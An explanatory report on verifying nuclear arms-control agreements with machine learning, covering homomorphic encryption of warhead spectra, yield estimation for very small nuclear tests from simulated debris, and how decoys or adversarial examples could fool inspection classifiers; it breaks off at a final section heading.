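Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version of the scheme shows how. The secret key is *s* = 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as on a clock face with 1,000 hours. To encrypt a digit *m*, the user picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, computes

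*b* = *a* × *s* + 100 × *m* + *e*,

and sends the pair (*a*, *b*). With *a* = 31 and *e* = 3, the digit 2 becomes (31, 420). With *a* = 58 and *e* = −2, the digit 3 becomes (58, 704).

Someone without the key can add the pairs to get (89, 124), where 1,124 wraps around to 124. The key holder then computes 124 − 89 × 7 = −499, which wraps around to 501. Rounded to the nearest hundred and divided by 100, this gives 5, the sum of 2 and 3. Whoever did the addition never saw any of these three digits. Real schemes replace *a* and *s* with lists of hundreds of numbers, and the random errors make the key hard to work out.

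The errors also limit the calculation, because they grow as it proceeds. Multiplying the first pair by 4 gives the right answer, 8, but raises the error from 3 to 12. Once the error passes 50, the result rounds to the wrong digit. A step called bootstrapping resets the error to a low level. In the scheme used by Turturica and Iancu, it can also apply any function from a lookup table at the same time, which is useful for a neural network because it alternates between weighted sums and nonlinear functions. But bootstrapping takes over 90% of the running time, according to *A Scalable Architecture for Efficient Multi-bit Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ma, Xu and Wills, 2025).

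### Why the encrypted network had to be small

The amount of computation bootstrapping needs depends on how many different values an encrypted number can take. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) states that it grows as 2ˡ for a number of *l* bits, so each extra bit doubles it. Concrete, the encryption library that Turturica and Iancu used, allowed at most seven bits, or 128 values.

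Neural networks quickly exceed that limit. If a layer adds up 30 inputs that each range from 0 to 31, the sum can reach 930. The developers therefore have to keep the layers narrow and the values small, and round whatever does not fit.

Turturica and Iancu could not run the full network under encryption, so they built a smaller one that processes a single detector's spectrum at a single point of the scan. Its input is 750 numbers instead of 5.4 million. It cannot compare shapes, and its 34 test pairs involved only changes in composition. On unencrypted data it judged all 34 pairs correctly but was only about 90% accurate on the random scenes, so the warhead pairs seem to have been easier.

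They then ran the encrypted version 16 times on the same 34 pairs, because the random errors in the encryption can change the answer. Accuracy fell to 93.4%. Every pair the network accepted as a match was genuine (100% precision), but it accepted only 77.5% of the genuine pairs (77.5% recall) and raised a false alarm on the other 22.5%.

These three figures are consistent if 10 of the 34 pairs were genuine. Over 16 runs, the network would then have accepted 124 of 160 genuine pairs and rejected all 384 decoy pairs, for 508 correct answers out of 544. The perfect record against decoys therefore comes from about 24 different pairs. The accuracy figure also overstates the network's performance, because most pairs were decoys. At a dismantling plant where nearly every object is genuine, accuracy would be close to 77.5%.

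Turturica and Iancu regard the false alarms as tolerable because an alarm would prompt a closer look. Repeating the calculation might clear many of them, given that the unencrypted network made no errors on these pairs. If each run fails independently, a genuine object has about an 8% chance of failing at least three runs out of five. If the rounding always causes the same few pairs to fail, repeating the calculation won't help them.

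The small network was also slow. The encrypted test took about 350 hours on a single processor thread. That is 39 minutes per pair if the total covers all 16 runs, or about 10 hours per pair if it covers only one. Either speed would be acceptable for an inspection, since nobody needs the answer in real time. The seven-bit limit was a more serious obstacle than speed.

### What newer encryption tools could do

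That limit is now out of date, because Zama, which develops Concrete, has since extended its machine-learning software to 16-bit values, or about 65,000 different numbers. Using the full range still takes a lot of computation. The networks that *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) runs with Concrete have four-bit weights, six-bit lookup tables and narrowed layers.

Another scheme, CKKS, handles many numbers at once and accepts small rounding errors. *FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025) used it to run ResNet-20, a standard image-recognition network, on an encrypted photograph in 403 seconds on a consumer processor. *NPUFHE* (2026) cut the time for the same network to 9.87 seconds on a specialised AI chip. Encryption lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, from 92.41% to 92.21%, compared with the 6.6 points that Turturica and Iancu lost.

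Each of those photographs contains 3,072 numbers, and a pair of full warhead measurements contains about 3,500 times as many. If the running time grew in proportion, the AI chip would need around 10 hours. Memory could be a bigger problem, because Njungle and colleagues needed 20.4 GB for one photograph. Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues still conclude in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) that time and memory restrict encrypted networks to "severely reduced models and datasets". The full warhead network looks closer to feasible than it did in 2023, but none of the newer tests used it.

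### An authority that owns the algorithm

Turturica and Iancu add a third party to the inspection, an independent authority that owns the algorithm and supervises the procedure. The host owns the warhead and the measuring equipment. The host and inspector first submit test measurements to check that the equipment and the network work. The warhead then goes through the same measurement, and the authority runs the network on encrypted data. The authority learns only the encrypted measurements and how many there were.

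The authority also withholds the network from both the host and the inspector. A host with a copy could start from its genuine warhead's spectrum and calculate which small changes would mislead the network. Turturica and Iancu expect that most spectra found this way would not correspond to any object someone could build. Even if they are right, a cheating host needs only one that does. Limiting the number of test measurements makes such a search harder. Withholding the network also prevents the inspector from examining it, whereas Sandia published its method for generating training data so that any state could check and retrain the classifier.

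The paper does not specify who holds the decryption key. In the usual arrangement, which Njungle and colleagues describe, the party that supplies the data holds the key and is the only one who can read the answer. Here that would be the host, who could then report a pass whatever the network's output. If an inspector or an authority held the key instead, they could read the secret measurement. The host and inspector could also split the key so that decryption needs both of them, and agree to decrypt only the verdict.

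Encryption also does not show that the encrypted numbers came from the object in the beam. A host that controls the equipment could encrypt the reference measurement again and submit it as the new one. Turturica and Iancu rule this out by assuming that nobody has tampered with any step from measurement to analysis. But the detector electronics handle the full spectrum before encryption, so the inspector would still have to authenticate them and the host would have to certify them. Kowitt and colleagues use a few large analogue parts in their neutron system to make both jobs easier.

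Rival states would have to agree on the encryption too. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) designed a system for tracking warheads through encrypted records. They combined an American and a Russian standard so that the records stay protected as long as one of the two is sound. A homomorphic scheme would need to provide similar reassurance for decades, because the authority would be holding an encrypted map of a warhead that might still be in service.

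### Bad measurements that nobody can see

Physicists usually notice a faulty spectrum by plotting it and seeing that peaks are too wide, in the wrong place or missing. Turturica and Iancu acknowledge that encryption removes this check. They rely on the network to handle poor resolution and bad positioning, so the matching pairs in training include both.

The training data did not include other faults, such as drift in the amplification. If it drifts by 0.1% between the two measurements, a peak at 2.2 MeV moves by 2.2 keV, nearly two energy channels. The network could misclassify this shift as a different isotope. An honest host would then face an accusation that nobody could investigate without decrypting the data.

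A fault that leaves both measurements without useful data could have the opposite effect, because the two results would be nearly identical and the network might report a match. The parties could guard against both kinds of fault by measuring a non-secret object before and after each warhead and leaving those spectra unencrypted. This would catch a lasting fault, but not one that appeared only while the warhead was in the beam.

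## Estimating the yield of very small nuclear tests from simulated debris

Inspectors checking a nuclear test ban would also need models trained on simulations, because no state will hand over measurements from a banned test. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues trained models on simulated gamma spectra of debris from very small nuclear experiments. The models estimate the yield, the energy an experiment released through fission.

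### What counts as a test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. It bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggested in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may therefore believe the treaty allows small chain reactions. The United States reads the treaty as banning any explosive experiment with a supercritical chain reaction, one that sustains itself and grows. This reading, which specialists call the zero-yield standard, allows subcritical experiments, in which the chain reaction dies out.

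If *N* is the number of neutrons at time *t*, then

d*N*/d*t* = α*N*,

where α is positive in a supercritical reaction and negative in a subcritical one. Suppose α stays at +0.1 per 10 nanoseconds (an invented value). After half a microsecond, the number of neutrons has grown by a factor of e⁵, or 148. With α at −0.1 it has fallen below 1% of its starting value, and with α at +0.2 it has grown 22,000-fold.

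Subcritical and slightly supercritical experiments both use explosives to compress plutonium, usually inside a steel vessel underground. *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2023) reports that planned American subcritical experiments would produce about 10 billion fissions, releasing as much energy as roughly 0.1 milligrams of TNT. The United States ran slightly supercritical experiments between 1958 and 1961, and kept the energy released by each below that of about half a kilogram of TNT.

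The treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, according to its head, Robert Floyd, quoted in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026). That is a million times the energy of those American experiments. Larger events can also be ambiguous. The US government accuses China of a secret test on 22 June 2020, when a station in Kazakhstan recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the monitoring organisation could not determine their cause from that data alone. *Onsite Verification Of The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban At Very Low Yields* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2021) points out that the only outside evidence of experiments in the kilogram range might be satellite images of suspiciously large vessels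 going into tunnels.

### How debris records the yield

An inspector who could reach the vessel afterwards would have much more evidence. Fission leaves radioactive products such as niobium-95 and caesium-137, and some of their gamma rays pass through the vessel's steel. The more fissions there were, the stronger these gamma rays are compared with those from the leftover plutonium. A test that yields the equivalent of 1 kg of TNT from a kilogram of plutonium splits only about one plutonium atom in 20 million.

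The 2026 models use the ratio *R* of a fission product's gamma line to plutonium-239's line at 375 keV. In simplified form,

*R* = *C* × *S* × *D* × (*r* + *cY*/*m*).

*Y* is the yield and *m* the mass of plutonium-239. *S* describes how the steel weakens the two lines differently, *D* describes radioactive decay since the test, and *r* accounts for fission products that were already in the plutonium. *C* and *c* are known nuclear constants. The inspector measures *R* to estimate *Y*, but may not know *S*, *D*, *r* or *m*.

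Steel absorbs the 375 keV line more strongly than niobium-95's line at 766 keV. With typical absorption values, the same debris gives a niobium ratio about three times as high behind 8 cm of steel as behind 3 cm. One ratio alone could therefore mislead an inspector badly, but several together can reveal the steel's thickness and the time since the test. Ruthenium-106 emits gamma rays at many energies, and their relative strengths after passing through the steel depend on its thickness. Barium-140 halves every 13 days and ruthenium-106 about once a year, so their proportions change as the debris ages.

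The plutonium mass is harder to recover. If the yield and the mass both double, *Y*/*m* stays the same, and so do all the ratios.

### Sixty-six million simulated measurements

The simulation begins years before the test, because plutonium produces a few fission products while it sits in storage. OpenMC, a Monte Carlo program, calculates the fissions during storage for a solid sphere and for a shell, and a second program, decaypy, tracks their products. For the test itself, OpenMC simulates a million neutron histories through the compressed plutonium and the vessel. ONIX then calculates which isotopes the test produces and how they decay over the following months.

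Next, the simulation spreads the debris evenly over the inner wall of the vessel. OpenMC tracks the gamma rays through the steel to a germanium detector 20 cm away, whose response broadens the spectral lines. Finally, random draws add counting noise to produce ten noisy versions of each spectrum.

| Setting | Range | Values simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.1 mg to 1,000 kg of TNT | 1,000 |
| Time since the test | 30 to 365 days | 11 |
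| Vessel thickness | 3 to 8 cm | 6 |
| Plutonium mass | 0.15 to 3 kg | 10 |
| Shape before the test | Shell or solid sphere | 2 |
| Measuring time | 1.5 to 24 hours | 5 |

Ten noisy copies of every combination make 66 million spectra. The team calculated 82 ratios from each spectrum and set a ratio to zero if the fission line was too weak to detect. They discarded spectra in which the plutonium line was undetectable. In their analysis of high yield thresholds, this removed 25% of the examples with the least plutonium and 2.6% of those with the most. A real inspection could also produce a spectrum that the model cannot use.

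### Trees did better than a small neural network

The team trained six types of model to determine whether a yield exceeded a threshold. They compared them by F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged tests that really exceeded the threshold and *R* (here, recall) is the share of excessive tests that the model flagged.

| Model | Threshold 1 g | Threshold 1 kg | Threshold 100 kg |
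|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Random forest | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Single decision tree | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Neural network | 0.903 | 0.993 | 0.969 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.892 | 0.994 | 0.954 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.882 | 0.975 | 0.908 |

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the niobium ratio is above some value, and outputs a number. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, each trained on the error left by the earlier ones. If the trees so far add up to 1.5 and the right answer is 2, the next tree is trained to predict the missing 0.5. The neural network had only two layers of 100 units, so its lower scores are weak evidence against neural networks in general.

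The team notes that these scores are inflated because most of the simulated yields were far from the threshold. When they restricted XGBoost to yields within a factor of ten of each threshold, it still scored above 0.96 on every measure. Nearly all the errors were for yields close to the threshold. With a 10 kg threshold, the model missed 2% of tests with a 13 kg yield and falsely flagged 13% of those with a 9 kg yield. With a 1 kg threshold, accuracy was above 95% even for yields 100 g away.

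A second version of XGBoost estimated the yield itself. Its average error was 12.4% for yields between 1 g and 100 kg, and 80% of its estimates fell between 16.5% too low and 19.7% too high.

The team tested the models on a fifth of the spectra at a time and trained them on the rest. They kept the noisy copies of each spectrum together, so that a model could not train on one copy and be tested on another. But neighbouring yields in the simulation are only about 2.3% apart, so for almost every test spectrum, the training data included one with nearly the same yield and the same vessel, plutonium mass and date. The team does not report results for values between those in the table, such as a vessel 4.5 cm thick.

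This could matter a lot for the plutonium mass. The ratios alone barely constrain the mass, yet the estimates were accurate even though it varied by a factor of 20. The model may be using which lines are too weak to detect, since that depends on the absolute amount of debris. This would fit the team's finding that telling the model the mass helped at high yields, where the fission lines are easy to detect anyway. The team also found that the model learned separate rules for particular masses, but a real test could involve a mass other than the ten simulated. Which lines are detectable would also depend on the detector's distance and the background radiation, and the team does not list either among the settings it varied.

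### A yield does not settle whether a test was legal

The team first tried to classify tests directly by the zero-yield standard. Their earlier conference paper, *Developing a machine learning-based verification method for subcritical nuclear tests* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported 97% accuracy at separating subcritical from supercritical tests. They used thousands of simulated spectra, all from one month after the test, and left wider variation in the settings to later work.

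By 2026 the researchers had concluded that α affects the spectrum only through its effect on the yield. The 2025 classifier therefore presumably distinguished simulated subcritical tests from supercritical ones by their yields, and its 97% result would depend on how far apart those yields were.

The yield also depends on how many fissions start the reaction. *Verification technologies for the zero-yield standard*, a poster by the same team (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and colleagues), shows that a test with a yield of 1 kg of TNT must have been supercritical, whereas one of 1 g could have been either subcritical or supercritical. One gram of TNT corresponds to about 130 trillion fissions. If a subcritical reaction turned each starting fission into 100 in total, the host would need 1.3 trillion starting fissions to reach that yield. Inspectors would have to examine the neutron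 source to find out whether the host could have produced that many.

According to the 2026 paper, the highest possible subcritical yield is a few tens of grams, which leaves a wide margin for error with larger tests. The estimate for a 1 kg test would have to be too low by a factor of about 33 to come out at 30 g, so an error of 20% or even a factor of two in the simulation would not change the conclusion.

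The team instead favours a treaty with a fixed yield limit, which would be easier to verify than the sign of α. But the margin would disappear, because states could legally test just below the limit, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. During the original negotiations, the United States proposed a limit of 1.8 kg and the United Kingdom 45 kg. The team is fairly confident that tests limited to about 1 g would not help a state with little experience develop new warheads, but is unsure how much such a limit would restrain established nuclear powers.

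*Real-time Verification of Very Low-yield Tests With Prompt Gamma-rays Spectrometry* describes a more direct way to measure α, by recording gamma rays during the experiment. A rising rate would indicate a supercritical reaction. The host would have to let inspectors install the detector beforehand, so this method could not settle a dispute about a past test.

### When the real settings fall outside the simulated range

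The team did test this for the settings it varied. They trained models on narrow ranges, such as vessels 5 to 6 cm thick, and tested them on the full range of 3 to 8 cm. They did the same for the time since the nuclear test (90 to 260 days), the plutonium mass (1.05 to 2.10 kg) and the yield. In every case, performance was worst when the test range was wider than the training range. Yield estimates were accurate inside the training range but very inaccurate outside it.

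Decision trees are particularly poor at extrapolating beyond their training data. Each branch ends in a fixed number, so a model trained on yields up to 10 kg has little basis for predicting a yield far above 10 kg, however strong the fission lines are. The team therefore recommends training on wide ranges. Doing so mostly did not reduce accuracy, although a needlessly wide range of plutonium masses made the model less accurate at high yields. The team also found that knowing the time since the test improved results at low yields, but a wrong date or mass from the host would make the model perform worse than it would with no such information.

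The simulations also used only one isotopic mix for the plutonium and one type of steel for the vessels. The team tried other arrangements of the debris and found little change in the spectra, but the ratios still depend on the assumption that plutonium and its fission products spread in the same way. Caesium and iodine evaporate much more easily than plutonium, so they might settle elsewhere. If the part of the wall facing the detector held 30% less of every fission product than in the simulation, a 13 kg test would be estimated at about 9 kg and probably be judged within a 10 kg limit. Measuring from several sides might reveal the error.

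The models' output includes no warning for the inspector in such cases. The team reports average errors on simulated data but leaves margins of uncertainty for individual estimates to future work. One method it suggests is conformal prediction, which sets a margin wide enough to cover, say, 90% of the errors on examples with known answers. If those examples are all simulated, the margin will not account for mistakes in the simulation itself.

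### Checking the model without a banned test

Researchers can study seismic detection by setting off chemical explosives instead of nuclear ones. The United States did this underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of small explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Chemical explosives leave no fission products, so yield estimates based on debris have to be checked in other ways.

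The easiest check is to simulate the same tests with independent programs and give the resulting spectra to the trained model. Developers have checked parts of the chain separately, including OpenMC's treatment of gamma rays and its detector model, but the team did not repeat the whole chain with other software. It has published its code and 13.2 million sets of ratios, so another group could do this. Replacing ONIX would be especially useful, because the lead author helped to write it. A disagreement would expose programming mistakes or oversimplified physics. It could be large, as Lalor and colleagues found when they switched from GADRAS to Geant4. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both programs might use the same nuclear data tables or model the debris as evenly spread.

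Records from old experiments could expose errors in those shared assumptions. *Hydronuclear experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes experiments that Los Alamos ran from 1958 to 1961, some subcritical and some supercritical. Germanium detectors came into use only later in the 1960s, so any gamma spectra from those experiments would have much lower energy resolution than the simulated ones. Measuring the old debris today would not replace those spectra. After 65 years, about 22% of the caesium-137 would remain, but the niobium-95 and ruthenium-106 that the models rely on would have decayed away.

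Old debris could still show whether caesium and plutonium settled in the same places, but it is hard to get to. *Nuclear Tests Consequences Elimination. “Kolba” Containers Preservation* (2022), from Kazakhstan's national nuclear centre (NNC RK), describes how Kazakh and Russian specialists sealed six Soviet test vessels behind concrete, partly to protect sensitive information about nuclear testing.

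The best-controlled check would use irradiated plutonium. A laboratory could expose a small sample to neutrons, determine the number of fissions independently, and measure the sample behind steel for a year. It could add unirradiated plutonium to reproduce the ratios expected from a test. The measurements would include a real background and would reveal errors in the decay data, the absorption of gamma rays by steel and the detector response. The sample would not have been through an explosion, so the check could not show how debris spreads. Neutrons from an ordinary research reactor would also be slower than those in a test and would produce a slightly different mix of fission products.

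Permitted subcritical experiments would supply real debris. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, offered to host international observers and proposed reciprocal radiation measurements with Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* still recommends her proposal. These measurements could show how plutonium spreads inside a vessel and whether the model mistakes a permitted experiment for a violation. They would reveal little about the model's errors at a yield of 1 kg, because a subcritical experiment produces so few fissions that their gamma rays may be undetectable. The host would also have to delay burying its vessels until inspectors had measured them. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues described burial as the usual practice in 2023.

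## Decoys and concealment that the training data leave out

Irradiated plutonium and old test debris could reveal unintentional errors in a simulation, but they would not show how a classifier performs against someone trying to fool it. An average error rate gives a fair idea of the damage from detector drift, because drift happens regardless of which objects the classifier gets wrong. The same average can understate the risk from a cheating host, who looks for an object that the classifier gets wrong and presents that one.

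### The average decoy and the chosen one

Let *a*(*d*) be the probability that the classifier accepts decoy *d* as genuine, and *P*(*d*) the share of the test set that consists of that decoy. A test measures the average,

average false acceptance = Σ *P*(*d*) *a*(*d*).

A host that knows the classifier well can pick the best decoy from *D*, the set of all decoys it is able to build. Its chance of success is

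worst-case false acceptance = max *a*(*d*), for *d* in *D*.

If 99 kinds of decoy never pass and one always does, a test that covers all 100 equally gives an error rate of 1%, but a host that uses the one that passes succeeds every time. A test that leaves out that kind gives an error rate of zero.

The host has to find that decoy first. Suppose each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being one that the classifier accepts. The chance that at least one of 50 candidates passes is

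1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the host can't test its 50 candidate decoys beforehand, it must pick one blindly, and the classifier will catch it 99% of the time. With a copy of the classifier, the host can test all 50 in private and cheat only if one passes. This raises its chance of success to 40%, with little risk of rejection. With 300 candidates, the chance is 95%, even though the classifier's average error rate is still 1%.

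In practice, candidate decoys are not independent. Fifty variations on one idea will tend to pass or fail together, which makes a successful one harder to find. But a host with a copy of the classifier does not have to search at random, since the scores of failed decoys show which changes help.

Small test sets are weak evidence even of a classifier's average error rate. Turturica and Iancu's encrypted network rejected all of about 24 decoy pairs. If those pairs had been drawn at random from everything a host might build, a network that accepts 11% of such decoys would still have rejected them all 6% of the time.

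### Decoys made of the wrong material

In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, which reports the MIT experiment, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian divide decoys into two broad categories. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but contains a less valuable material, such as reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade. A geometric hoax contains the right isotopes in the right amounts, but in a form that would not work as a weapon.

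Template systems make a useful comparison for classifiers, because the physics of the measurement determines which decoys pass, with no training set involved. The MIT experiment tested the isotopic category. Plates of depleted uranium between slabs of plastic represented the warhead, and lead plates with almost the same mass per unit area represented the decoy. For each object, the team added up the strength *T* of six uranium-238 lines and calculated how far it was from the reference:

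ν = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) / √(δ₁² + δ₀²),

where 1 is the candidate, 0 is the reference, and δ is the uncertainty in *T*. Replacing all the uranium gave ν between 7.9 and 10.7, and replacing half of it gave 4.6. A genuine object measured again the next day gave 1.7. With an alarm at 3, every verdict was correct. With an alarm at 5, which Vavrek and colleagues suggest if avoiding false alarms has priority, the half-replaced decoy would have passed.

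Smaller substitutions would be harder to catch. If ν is roughly proportional to the share of uranium replaced, replacing a tenth would give a ν of about 0.9, and the inspector would have to measure about ten times as long to reach the alarm threshold of 3. But Vavrek and colleagues attribute most of the genuine object's ν of 1.7 to day-to-day changes in the beam. If such a change lasted through the longer measurement, the genuine object's ν would reach about 5 and trigger a false alarm, so the inspector would also need a steadier beam.

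Engel and Danagoulian, in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used neutrons of 1 to 200 eV, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. They had no plutonium, so molybdenum stood in for plutonium-239 and tungsten for plutonium-240. The reference object was 90% molybdenum by length. In measurements of about five minutes, the system clearly rejected decoys with 50% and 10% molybdenum. In simulations with plutonium, five minutes was also enough to detect reactor-grade plutonium substituted for weapons-grade.

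Of these experiments, only the one by Kowitt and colleagues (2026) used weapons-usable material. Its measurements of highly enriched and depleted uranium differed by six standard errors. If the signal changes linearly with uranium-235 content, an equally precise measurement would detect half that difference in content at three standard errors. Detecting a tenth of it at the same confidence would take about 25 times as long. The result comes from two days when the neutron source was stable. On another day, count rates varied by more than 15% between identical set-ups. The circuit counts its two time windows one after the other, so a change in the source between them would alter the ratio of the counts.

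Neutron imaging with preloaded detectors is weakest in this category. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested a version that used 14 MeV neutrons, which interact in much the same way with different isotopes of an element. Vavrek and colleagues object that such an image cannot by itself distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. Philippe and colleagues propose repeating the measurement at other neutron energies, where the isotopes are easier to tell apart.

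### Decoys with the wrong shape

Philippe and colleagues built their reference object from aluminium and steel cubes and placed a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. As in the film version of the protocol, the host preloads the detectors with a negative of the genuine object, so a matching object gives about the same reading in every detector, roughly 1,200 bubbles in this experiment.

The test adds up the departures from that flat reading,

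*T* = Σ (*N* − *N*ₘₐₓ)² / (2*N*ₘₐₓ + *N*ᵣₑ𝒻),

where *N* is the final count in a detector, *N*ₘₐₓ the expected count, and *N*ᵣₑ𝒻 the count behind the reference object alone. Chance variation gives a *T* of about 7 on average. The genuine object scored 6.6. Reversing the pattern gave 453, adding a steel cube gave 133 and removing one gave 88, all far beyond chance. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave only 17.9, which chance would produce about 1.3% of the time. An alarm set at 1% would have let that decoy through, although doubling the number of bubbles should bring it well below that level.

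Engel and Danagoulian tested a box as a decoy for a cylinder with the same materials along the beam. The two were indistinguishable head on, as the team intended. After a rotation of 45° or 90°, they differed by far more than chance would explain, while a genuine cylinder passed at all three angles. Vavrek and colleagues did not test a geometric decoy, and Kowitt and colleagues leave such a test to future work.

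| System | Measured materials | Wrong material | Wrong shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron imaging with preloaded detectors | Aluminium, steel | One borderline result | Three patterns rejected |
| Nuclear resonance fluorescence | Depleted uranium, lead, aluminium, plastic | All four comparisons rejected at an alarm of 3 | Not tested |
| Neutron resonance (2019) | Molybdenum, tungsten | Two decoys rejected | Box rejected after turning |
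| Neutron resonance with analogue circuit (2026) | Highly enriched and depleted uranium | One decoy rejected | Not tested |

No group tested plutonium or a complete warhead, and together the groups tested about a dozen decoys. That would be a tiny test set for machine learning, so the case for these systems depends on an argument from physics about the decoys nobody tested.

### Why most other decoys should fail

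In the neutron resonance method, the share *T* of neutrons of energy *E* that pass straight through an object satisfies

−ln *T*(*E*) = Σ σᵢ(*E*) *n*ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the amount of isotope *i* along the beam and σᵢ(*E*) is how strongly it absorbs or scatters neutrons of that energy. Each energy gives one equation that a decoy must satisfy.

Suppose isotope A has a σ of 10 at one energy and 1 at another, and isotope B has the reverse (invented figures). An object with nine units of A and one of B gives 91 at the first energy and 19 at the second. No other mixture of A and B gives both numbers. If the host may add a third material, two measurements no longer determine the mixture, and the inspector needs a third energy. Engel and Danagoulian compared about 1,200 energy bins, which leaves the host little freedom even with many materials. Counting noise allows small deviations, though, and they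 say future research should prove systematically that no combination of other elements can reproduce the signature of uranium or plutonium.

These equations cover a single line through the object. Rotating the object at random adds a new set of equations for each angle, and the host cannot tailor the decoy to angles that the inspector has not yet picked. Engel and Danagoulian report that two or three angles were sufficient in earlier MIT work. They also recommend shifting the object at random, because rotation alone cannot expose every difference between symmetrical objects.

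Philippe and colleagues express the same confidence as a formal assumption. They suppose that for any decoy that differs significantly from the reference, some combination of angle and neutron energy exists at which it passes with probability at most β. With *n* objects including the reference, a host that prepares false detectors to match its decoys then escapes with probability at most

1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*).

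For *n* = 10 and β = 0.1, this is 19%. The first term is the chance that the inspector's random assignment pairs every false detector set with a decoy. Unlike a test-set average, the formula covers the worst case, because β has to hold for every decoy. But β is an assumption, and the four altered patterns do not establish its value for warheads. The 19% also applies only at an angle and energy that reveal the decoy. If one combination in ten does so, a single random choice will usually miss the decoy.

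Physical limits weaken these arguments in practice. The MIT test objects had 11 and 17 grams of material per square centimetre of beam, while published warhead models have about 50 to 200. Plutonium-239 and uranium-235 also have weaker lines than uranium-238. Vavrek and colleagues calculate that the hardest model would need about 13,000 times the beam exposure of their experiment. They expect a purpose-built facility to deliver that exposure in about five hours per angle.

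The neutrons used in Engel and Danagoulian's method would barely get through a warhead's explosive, so the method applies to a plutonium core that the host has already removed under supervision. In simulation, a five-minute measurement detected a core reduced in size by 2 mm. Detecting a change of 0.1 mm would take 400 times as much data. At that sensitivity, ordinary variation between genuine cores could cause false alarms.

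Secrecy also makes decoys harder to detect. Kowitt and colleagues reduce the spectrum to two counts, which protects the host but leaves a single ratio for a decoy to match. They suggest stepping a narrow window across one resonance to make deception harder, though this would take longer. Sandia's linear gamma classifier has a similar problem, because the four totals that hide the design could also hide a decoy. A learned classifier also lacks the physical argument, since its training examples determine which differences affect the verdict.

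### Small changes that mislead a learned classifier

A template test fails when two different objects produce nearly the same measurement. A learned classifier can also give opposite answers to two nearly identical measurements. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to cause an error. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evasion Attacks* uses the broader term "evasion attack" for attempts to fool a machine-learning system or hide something from it.

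Random noise of the same size is much less harmful because its effects mostly cancel. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to *n* channels and each channel changes by a small amount. Random changes move the score by about √*n* times that amount, while changes chosen to push the score the same way move it by *n* times that amount. With 8,127 channels, the chosen changes are about 90 times as effective as random ones.

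Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, showed that small changes designed to mislead a classifier can still work when a real sensor captures the altered input. They printed slightly altered images, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier, which still misclassified a large fraction of them. The researchers had not adjusted the changes to account for the camera. They also cite earlier evidence that an input designed to mislead one model often misleads another. A host without a copy of the inspector's classifier might therefore train its own and design misleading inputs with that, and Sandia's method for producing training data is public.

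Sandia researchers have found the same weakness in nuclear inspection images. In *Deep Deception*, Farley and Katinas attacked a subset of the Limbo images of uranium cylinders with changes invisible to the human eye, and a highly accurate model misclassified every altered image. In 2022 slides with the same title, Farley, Gastelum and Shead describe the contest between attack and defence as having "no winners".

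The most relevant evidence comes from *Application of adversarial learning for identification of radionuclides in gamma-ray spectra*, in which small, deliberate changes to spectra fooled a network that identifies isotopes. The changes took account of counting statistics. The network's developers trained it on simulated spectra and tested its performance on real measurements from a cadmium telluride detector. They propose adversarial training, which teaches the network to resist such changes.

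No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to examine deliberate small changes to gamma spectra. The closest recent work is in medicine. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) used adversarial examples to look for weaknesses in a network that locates faint objects in X-ray scans of a test dummy (*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*). Their attacks require full access to the network.

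These results probably overstate the danger in one respect. The image attacks could change each pixel almost independently, but a host has to change a physical object, and each change alters many energy channels at once in a pattern set by physics. If 20 numbers describe the object, the host can vary the spectrum in only 20 independent ways, and the advantage over random changes falls from a factor of about 90 to √20, or about 4.5.

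However, a host does not have to hide its changes from a person, as the image attackers did by keeping theirs small. No inspector sees the spectrum behind an information barrier, so a decoy's measurement can look nothing like a warhead's as long as the classifier accepts it.

### Training on more decoys and flagging strange measurements

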